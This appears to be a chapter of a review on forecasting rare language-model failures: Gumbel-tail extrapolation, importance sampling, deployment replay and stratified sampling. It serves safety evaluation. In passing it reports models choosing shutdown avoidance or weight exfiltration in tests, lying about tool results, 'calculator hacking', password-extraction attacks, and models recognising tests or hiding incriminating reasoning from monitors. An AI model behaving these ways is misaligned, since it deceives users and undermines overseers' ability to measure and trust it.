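Some tails with a Gumbel limit are noticeably curved at practical sample sizes. For the standard normal distribution, the top 1 percent begins at 2.33 and the top 0.1 percent at 3.09. A line through these two points puts the start of the top 0.001 percent at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26.

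### The Gumbel-tail method

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues has five steps.

1. The tester draws m queries from the distribution of interest and estimates each one's elicitation probability p.
2. The tester converts each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. The tester ranks the scores and estimates the share of queries S(ψ) at or above each one. With 1,000 queries, this is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 2/1,000 for the next.
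4. The tester fits a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. To forecast the worst of n queries, the tester finds the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and converts it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The first logarithm spreads out tiny probabilities, so that one in a million and one in ten thousand are far apart. The second ensures that the extended line never gives a probability above 1.

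Suppose the top 1 percent of queries begins at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1 percent at 10⁻⁴. To keep the arithmetic short, the line here goes through these two points instead of the ten highest scores.

| Queries | Share at or above the level (percent) | Score ψ | log₁₀ p | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −2.63 | −6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | −2.22 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | −1.81 | −2.67 | 0.002 |
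| 100,000 | 0.001 | −1.41 | −1.78 | 0.017 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.41 to the score, which multiplies log p by about 2/3. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest p would typically not be much above 0.01 percent, but the forecast for the highest p among 100,000 queries is about 1.7 percent.

The forecast is sensitive to the top scores. If the second measurement had been 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.27 percent, and if it had been 3 × 10⁻⁴, 6.1 percent. An error of about a factor of three in one measurement changes the forecast by a factor of four to six. Fitting ten scores reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

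Jones and colleagues explain why these scores might have a Gumbel tail by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the average loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. The loss is −log p for the correct text. Searching through more queries for the highest p resembles more training, so −log p for the best query might follow a similar law. The analogy doesn't prove this, so the straight line still has to be tested.

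### Three measures of risk

From the fitted tail, Jones and colleagues calculate three quantities.

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example it is 1.7 percent for 100,000 queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If the line in the example continues far enough, about one query in 2.4 billion has a probability above 50 percent.
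- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each of the n queries once, which is 1 − Πᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

In the example, the aggregate risk for 100,000 queries is roughly 10 percent, about six times the worst-query risk. Many queries, each with a probability of a few tenths of a percent or less, contribute to it. Blocking the worst query would remove less than a fifth of this risk.

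### Tests of the forecasts

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers forecast the worst-query risk from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the actual maximum in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which assumes that all the scores, not only the highest, follow a normal distribution.

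The Gumbel-tail forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and the log-normal forecasts by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail method's average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal error hardly changed. Underestimating the risk could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated it in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal model.

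Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

For most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance of one fixed sentence, which the researchers could compute from the model's token probabilities without sampling. This takes little compute, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled answers repeatedly and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts correctly predicted whether the maximum would exceed 50 percent 75 percent of the time.

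Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. They generated 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message, for example to make it a sales or medical assistant. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as gaining power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal model. For questions on which no evaluated prompt had made that choice more likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also not match what a model does in open-ended work.

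All the models in these tests date from 2024. The evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution, so the results don't cover distribution shifts that change worst-case performance. The deployments were also at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation sets, and much smaller than the billions of queries a popular model receives.

### When the line bends or misses a kind of query

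According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the forecast assumes that the tail stays straight out to the size of the deployment and that the evaluation set includes the kinds of query that produce the highest scores in deployment.

The forecast's error can be divided into three parts. The first is noise from which queries happened to be in the sample. With the usual way of ranking scores and a line fitted through the top ten, this noise makes the forecast too high on average. The second is curvature in the tail, which a straight line misses. A tail lighter than exponential, such as the normal distribution's, makes the forecast too high, and a heavier one makes it too low. The third comes from kinds of query missing from the evaluation set, and it always lowers the forecast.

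Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a kind on which the model fails half the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 contains about ten. If the evaluation set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and a line fitted to them cannot reveal the rare kind, however carefully it is fitted. A tester who already knew about the rare kind could sample it separately.

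Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chat models. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast for 2,050 prompts, based on 250 others, was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

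This contrasts with the 34 percent rate of underestimates in the earlier tests. A likely reason is that Jones and colleagues used one set of instructions to produce all the queries on a topic, so the queries were probably more alike than prompts from real users. The WildChat result is the better guide to mixed traffic, although it covers only one behaviour and mostly small models.

### Importance sampling for rare outputs

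The forecast also needs accurate elicitation probabilities. For a query with a probability of 10⁻⁴, a tester who samples 500 answers has a 95 percent chance of seeing no failure. Importance sampling reduces the number of samples by drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. It applies the weighting used earlier for shifted inputs to a model's outputs. If P(x) is the original model's probability of writing answer x and Q(x) the altered model's, the estimate from k answers is

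p ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is then 0.2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 50,000.

Angell and colleagues made the altered model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. They kept it close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities and switching back to the original partway through an answer. Their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy for the rarest failures, because 10,000 samples can't confirm an estimate of one in a million.

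They also used the estimates to predict the worst case on other queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30 percent of the 7,725 rewordings and reliably predicted the worst-case risk for the other 70 percent. But if they split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups. The test would then show that the method can predict results for new wordings of known requests, which is easier than predicting results for new requests.

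Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on much rarer events, with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹ that they could verify independently. They trained the altered model by adjusting the original's weights, and kept it close enough to the original that a few answers did not dominate the estimate. On GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, 95 percent of repeated estimates using 128 samples each fell within about 1.2 orders of magnitude for events rarer than 10⁻⁷. Many of these events were as simple as a particular token appearing, so the results show that the statistics can work for events this rare, but they don't show that a tester could measure harmful behaviour in a large model equally well.

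### Extrapolating from an amplified failure

Importance sampling fails when the altered model rarely produces some important form of the failure, because reweighting can't recover answers that never appeared. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares importance sampling with linear extrapolation.

The method applies to a model that fine-tuning (further training) has made safer. In the main example, the developers had fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. The method reverses the effect of fine-tuning on the token probabilities by an adjustable amount, α. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0 gives the model before fine-tuning, and higher values make the failure common. The tester picks a value at which failures are frequent but the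 failure rate has not begun to level off, then draws about 1,000 answers and labels them. The tester can compute how each answer's probability changes with α, so the failing answers give both the failure rate at that α and the slope of its logarithm.

Suppose the failure rate is 10 percent at α = 4 and its natural logarithm falls by 2 for each unit of α. The estimate for the fine-tuned model, five units away, is 0.1 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5 in a million.

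Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates the researchers had counted directly, some of which were as low as a few in 100,000. Measuring rates that low by counting can take hundreds of thousands of answers. The evidence comes from one model, short pieces of code and fixed prompts.

Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same answers by importance sampling. For one coding task with a true failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000, the amplified failures included none of the known failing programs. Importance sampling gave an estimate of 1.3 percent of the true rate, while the line gave 1.3 times the true rate. On the same task, with a copy of the model saved earlier in fine-tuning, the amplified failures covered 90 percent of the known ones. Importance sampling then gave 1.3 times the true rate, and the line gave five times. A tester can't measure this coverage in advance,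 but a large disagreement between the two estimates would be a warning.

### Reaching severe behaviour in stages

Both approaches need access to a model's token probabilities, which outside testers of commercial models often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* needs only prompts and answers. It estimates the share of prompts that lead to a severe behaviour, such as an extremely long answer, by splitting the rare event into a series of more common ones.

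The researchers estimated the probability that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, would give an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. They sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest answers, which all had at least 878 tokens. They then made small random changes to these prompts, keeping a change only if the new answer still had at least 878 tokens. The longest tenth of the new answers had at least 1,719 tokens. Repeating the process from those prompts raised this cutoff to 8,118 tokens, and in the last stage about a third of the answers reached 20,000. Multiplying the fractions from the four stages gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. The method used 3,700 prompts in total, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one answer that long.

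The averages of repeated runs agreed with direct sampling in four configurations where failures were more common, but the researchers didn't validate estimates of much smaller probabilities. The prompts were strings of 40 randomly selected tokens, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the first set sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using a different language model to choose the tokens could change the result greatly. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated share of very long answers was 54.5 percent with one set of prompts and 0.9 percent with another.

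The methods make different assumptions about the part of the tail that testers have not seen.

| Method | What varies | Assumption about the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | the query | The highest scores continue in a straight line, and the sample includes every kind of query that matters. |
| Angell and colleagues | the answer to one query | The altered model writes every important form of the failure often enough. |
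| Reichherzer and colleagues | the answer to a given prompt | The logarithm of the failure rate stays straight between the amplified model and the original. |
| *Quantifying Behavioral Tails* | the prompt | Small changes to prompts with milder problems lead to the severe ones. |

The last assumption resembles the one behind environmental contours, that failures extend to the inputs the tester examines. A search in stages could miss a severe failure surrounded by ordinary answers, like the narrow failure of the three-unit network. The first assumption is the hardest to check, because the tester cannot tell from the scores that a kind of query is missing from the sample.

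### Choosing how to score an estimate

The best estimator also depends on how a tester measures error. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show this with small models of one, two and four layers. Each estimator predicted how often random inputs would make a given token the model's first choice. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and earlier researchers had measured them with about four billion inputs. The rarest reference values are rough because an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would have occurred only about four times in that sample.

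One common measure of error, the Itakura–Saito loss, is r − log r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so testers cannot use it to compare methods that sometimes find no failures. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero and let the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

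The ranking of methods changed with that choice. When both kinds of error counted about equally, a staged search through the model's internal activations did best or tied for best. When underestimates counted much more, an older method did best because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that testers should choose an estimator to suit its use. An auditor looking for catastrophic risks may prefer estimates that are too high, while a team with limited time to investigate alarms may prefer less biased ones. The average log error in the tests by Jones and colleagues counts overestimates and underestimates equally, so readers need the separate figure for underestimates to judge the method's safety.

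### Training a model to fail predictably

Improving the forecaster can't help if a model's behaviour on common queries carries no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make its rare behaviour easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a larger set that stands in for deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the small set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

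In one test, users tried to extract a secret password from a language model's system prompt. Only 0.32 percent of the prompts were strong attacks, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The method reduced the error by a factor of 14, but training the agent only to do its task better reduced it by a factor of 15. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version of the method that changed the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

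A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed a safeguard that blocks direct pressure to raise risk scores and kept the same split throughout training, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33. But the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent, whereas with the safeguard it fell sharply. Because training used only the first token of each reply, the researchers also checked longer replies in a later version of the test. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

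The training requires scoring deployment-sized sets of inputs, which forecasting was meant to avoid. Training makes most sense for a developer who will later need many forecasts from small samples. Those samples also have to resemble the training sets, since Schwarzer and Niekum tested only kinds of input that the training had included.

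## Extreme cases compared with representative samples of real use

A tester with a limited budget has to choose between inputs that look hard and inputs drawn at random from the usage log. The failure rate on a random sample estimates how often users will encounter failures. A suite of hard cases can reveal failures that a random sample would almost never contain, but its failure rate depends on how the tester picked the cases.

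Suppose one conversation in a million mentions a particular drug, and a chat model gives dangerous advice in half of those conversations. A random sample of 100,000 conversations has only about a 5 percent chance of catching the failure. Twenty handwritten questions about the drug would almost certainly reveal it. But the developer couldn't tell from those twenty answers whether users would get such advice five times a year or 5,000 times.

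### The case for hard cases

In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue that average-case testing draws developers' attention away from rare, severe failures. An ordinary accuracy score gives every input, context and kind of error the same weight. In stop sign detection, for example, a missed sign lowers the score by the same amount whether or not a cyclist is crossing. A model that is 99 percent accurate gets the same score whether its errors on the other 1 percent of inputs are severe or harmless.

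They recommend that developers design tests for corner cases, as software engineers do, and rank failures by severity. For a self-driving car, overlooking a can in the road is much less serious than overlooking a pedestrian, even if both are rare.

The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, but studies of test selection support part of it. Wan and Wang, for example, found more failures by trying the strongest changes first than by testing at random. Driving data also show why hard cases are needed. The motorway recordings used by De Gelder and Op den Camp contained no near-collisions, so testers would learn little about how a car behaves in one by replaying them unchanged.

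Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend hard cases for finding failures, but they do not claim that a model that passes them will also handle ordinary inputs. A developer can also weight failures by severity in a random sample, so severity alone is not a reason to prefer hard cases.

### Replaying real conversations

The case for representative samples is that they give a failure rate directly and include failures nobody thought to test for. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has used such samples on a large scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the five-step method.

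1. The developer draws conversations at random from the recent traffic of the current model. It keeps each one up to a randomly chosen user message and deletes everything after it. The part it keeps is the prefix.
2. The new model, which the developer has not yet released, writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
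4. Another model grades the answers for known misbehaviours. The share of answers with each one is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, the developer grades real answers in the same way and compares the rates with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all from the versions that reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about tool results.

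The sample represented only part of the traffic. It left out business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. If the models answer differently in the excluded traffic, the forecasts don't apply to it, and premise 1 fails.

### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a suite of real conversations selected because earlier models had misbehaved in them. They asked which method better predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common with the next model. They had results from both methods for nine categories of disallowed content across three changes of model, giving 27 comparisons.

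In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

In three of the six cases that the hard prompts got wrong, they predicted no change in extremist content because no model had produced any on them, but the real rate rose, fell and then rose again. Excluding extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16, but excluding extremism the scores were 17 and 16 out of 24. Much of replay's advantage therefore comes from one category in which the hard prompts no longer produced failures.

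That is a weakness of the suite, though the real changes in extremism are also uncertain. The rate for GPT-5.1 was 2 in 100,000 answers, or about four incidents in a sample of 200,000.

The hard prompts in this comparison were chosen because an earlier model had failed on them, not because they were extreme on a measured variable such as length or topic. The result is therefore evidence against forecasting from old failures, not against extreme-case testing. To evaluate extreme-case testing, OpenAI would have to add a suite of, for example, the longest conversations in the log or those in the rarest languages.

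Choosing test prompts because an old model failed on them also biases comparisons with a new model. Suppose each model fails on 100 prompts out of a million, and 50 of those prompts are the same. On a suite made of the old model's 100 failures, the new model would fail half as often as the old one, although their real failure rates are equal. The suite would also omit the 50 prompts on which only the new model fails.

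OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on a later model, acknowledges this effect. Attackers had designed the prompts in one test to break earlier models, and the card says those models' lower scores are therefore expected and do not represent real traffic. But this bias doesn't explain all of the hard prompts' wrong predictions. They twice predicted a rise in help with violent wrongdoing when the real rate fell, whereas the bias would make the new model look better.

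### Predicting the rate

For each category, Williams and colleagues also forecast the rate itself for GPT-5.4. The table shows rates for eight of the 20 categories, in incidents per 100,000 answers. The third forecast uses GPT-5.2's rate unchanged.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate | Replay | Hard prompts | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
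| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replay's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 over three releases. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, though this is partly because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others.

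Replay forecasts were more accurate than those from the hard prompts in six of the nine categories where both were available. A failure rate on a hard suite does not directly predict the rate in real use, so the researchers fitted a straight line for each category, on logarithmic scales, between the suite's results and the real rates of earlier models. Each line had two free parameters but only three data points, one for each earlier model. Some of the error in the hard-prompt forecasts may come from having so few points, and a suite with results from more models might do better.

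Replay had no overall advantage over assuming no change. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Two common misbehaviours contributed most to that score. Replay did far better on lying about tools and far worse on fabricated facts.

Williams and colleagues point out that replay beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It did so in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The first comparison favors replay, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories selected for having changed, and a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be. Replay is still useful because it can warn of large changes, which a forecast of no change can never do.

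The largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far a developer can rely on the method in its current form.

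The researchers registered their hypotheses and first forecasts in advance, then improved the replay system after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made their method look worse. Its advantage over the hard prompts was still statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.047), and they caution that this final test no longer counts as confirmation of a prediction.

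### Where the errors came from

A replay forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the replay differs from real use in some other way. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. Any difference between these replayed answers and GPT-5.4's real ones had to come from the replay system. They also compared the replayed answers with GPT-5.4's answers to prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment, where any difference had to come from the change in traffic.

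The replay system caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the answers, which they say they have since fixed.

The test conditions (premise 6) mattered more here than changes in the inputs (premise 5), but that may not hold for other products. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 served the same chat product a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Misbehaviour rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than they did between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent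 conversations.

Conditions are hardest to reproduce when a model uses tools, because it may read files that have since changed or send requests to live systems. The researchers therefore had a second model, the simulator, imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, which is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

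OpenAI has since used replay on GPT-6 Astra. According to the Astra system card, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended on that reasoning, some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour being harder to detect.

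### Hard prompts and replay side by side

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of test for the same release, and different categories stood out in each. On the hard prompts, the new models did about as well as earlier ones except on gore. In the replay of GPT-5.5 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's only statistically significant changes were a rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of answers, and a fall in harmful answers about mental health, from 0.03 to 0.02 percent.

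These results don't necessarily conflict. The hard prompts tested three models and the replay only one, and the replay's threshold was loose enough to flag about one unchanged category in ten by chance. But the results show how a developer could read each kind of test. The poor result on gore means that some difficult requests now get worse answers, while the replay estimates how much of each kind of disallowed content an ordinary day's traffic will produce.

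The card states that error rates on the hard prompts do not represent average traffic. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and estimated the replay system's error at a median factor of 1.2. However, OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real rates because it had changed the replay system too much in between. GPT-5.4 is therefore still the latest model with published evidence that replay forecasts predict real rates.

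*GPT-5.6*, an outside commentary on the card, welcomes the move towards measuring rates in real traffic. It argues that for most disallowed content, typical behaviour matters more than what a determined user can extract. This seems right for insults, where one more incident does little harm, but less convincing for weapon instructions, where a single answer may be enough to cause serious harm.

### An old public sample as a substitute

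Only the developer of a commercial chat model has its log. To see whether outsiders could test a model without that log, OpenAI's researchers replayed WildChat, the public collection of real conversations that Schwarzer and Niekum used. Those conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, with much older models.

The forecasts for three GPT-5 models were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they were based on 100,000 WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75 when they were based on recent ChatGPT traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An old sample of real use can therefore roughly estimate the rates, but it predicts small differences between models poorly.

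In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95 percent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Testing on WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although those conversations predate the behaviour. This is a clear advantage over a suite of old failures, because ordinary questions can trigger a fault that no earlier model had.

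The forecasts were much worse for six misbehaviours related to tools and long tasks. WildChat has few conversations of that kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, a tool from Anthropic that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception. They replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models had published Petri scores. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these 11 models in the same order.

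This is the most favourable result for hard cases among these comparisons, and a surprising one, because the Petri scenarios look nothing like ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in serious situations, or that the Petri scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, which both methods would detect. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. Either way, the two methods agree only on the order of the models, so a tester still couldn't use Petri scores to predict how often users will see a failure.

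### Models that recognise tests

Premise 6 requires test conditions to resemble real ones. Unlike a drug or a speech transcriber, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently, which can make this premise false. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

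Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by giving GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as evaluations. For six groups of traditional evaluations, covering deception, cheating, mathematics, programming and research questions, it did so 98.9 to 100 percent of the time. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

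A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise reason about whether it is being tested. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation. They found such statements in 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of replayed ones. The rate was 26.8 percent in the tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims), but this average depends heavily on one test with a rate of 44 percent, which supplied more than half of the runs. Most of the other scheming tests had rates below 5 percent. The rate was zero in the programming and mathematics tests, although GPT-5.2 had identified nearly all of those as tests when asked.

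This comparison did not include the hard production prompts, so the results don't show whether a model recognises an input as a test because it is extreme. They do suggest that artificial format matters a great deal. OpenAI says that its evaluations drawn from real traffic don't have the recognition problem, which is plausible, but these measurements don't show it.

One reason to take extreme inputs from the log where possible is that even the longest real conversation probably still looks like a real conversation. A tester who builds a corner case by setting every variable to its limit may produce an input no user would send, and a model that detects this could pass the test but behave worse in use.

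### Oversampling the tail and reweighting

A tester doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of sample. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the measured distribution into groups, draws inputs at random within each group, and tests some groups more heavily than their share of traffic. The overall failure rate is then

p = Σ Wₕ pₕ,

where Wₕ is group h's share of real traffic and pₕ is the failure rate measured in that group. Multiplying by the shares corrects for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues propose this for future versions of replay, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90 percent chance of being absent from a replay of one million.

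Suppose the tail is the most extreme 1 percent of conversations by length. The model fails on 5 percent of the tail and on 0.01 percent of the rest, the bulk. The overall rate is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06 percent,

and about five out of six failures are in the tail. If the model instead fails on 0.1 percent of the bulk, the overall rate is 0.15 percent, and two thirds of the failures are outside the tail. The tail is still 50 times as dangerous per conversation, but a developer who tested only there would miss most of what users experience.

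The standard error of the overall rate, which measures how far the estimate typically is from the truth, is

√(Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ),

where nₕ is the number of tests in group h. With 10,000 tests and the lower bulk rate of 0.01 percent, the tester could divide them as follows.

| Tests in the tail | Tests in the bulk | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the tail's share of traffic) | 9,900 | 0.024 |
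| 1,800 | 8,200 | 0.012 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.014 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.031 |

Giving the tail 1,800 tests halves the error, which would take about four times as many tests with random sampling. This is close to the best division, in which each group's number of tests is proportional to Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). To calculate that division, the tester has to guess the failure rates pₕ, perhaps from the previous model's results. Putting 9,000 tests in the tail is worse than sampling at random, because the remaining 1,000 are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely on the other 99 percent of traffic.

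The gain depends on whether the groups separate risky inputs from safe ones. With a bulk failure rate of 0.1 percent, the best division gives only as much gain as running about a third more random tests. If conversation length were unrelated to failure, there would be no gain.

Testers can also form the groups with a model that predicts risk. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) did this for prompts that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, had answered safely five times in a row. Of 4,923 such prompts, 16 percent produced at least one unsafe answer in further sampling. Among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 41 percent did. That tenth is a good place to look for failures, but it contained only 201 of the 790 prompts that later failed, about a quarter.

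The paper warns that its scores are not estimates of failure probability. Stratified sampling doesn't require such estimates, since the tester uses the scores only to form groups and measures the failure rate in each. OpenAI has announced a similar tool, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out valuable conversations for safety evaluation.

Reweighting works only if the tester knows each group's share of traffic and draws inputs at random within each group. A collection of handpicked hard prompts meets neither condition, so OpenAI had to convert its suite's results with fitted lines. Similarly, in driving, a tester can simulate vehicles cutting in with a gap of 0.2 seconds and count the crashes, but calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how often such gaps occur. If the recordings contain almost none, the tester can only guess that frequency.

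When the conditions hold, the tester can also recalculate the overall rate after a distribution shift by replacing each group's old share with its new one, as in importance weighting.

The same calculation can include severity. If two thirds of failures are in the bulk, but a failure in the tail does 100 times as much harm as one in the bulk, the tail accounts for 98 percent of the expected harm. This is the strongest form of the point Rostamzadeh and colleagues make, and it justifies testing the tail much more heavily than its share of failures alone would.

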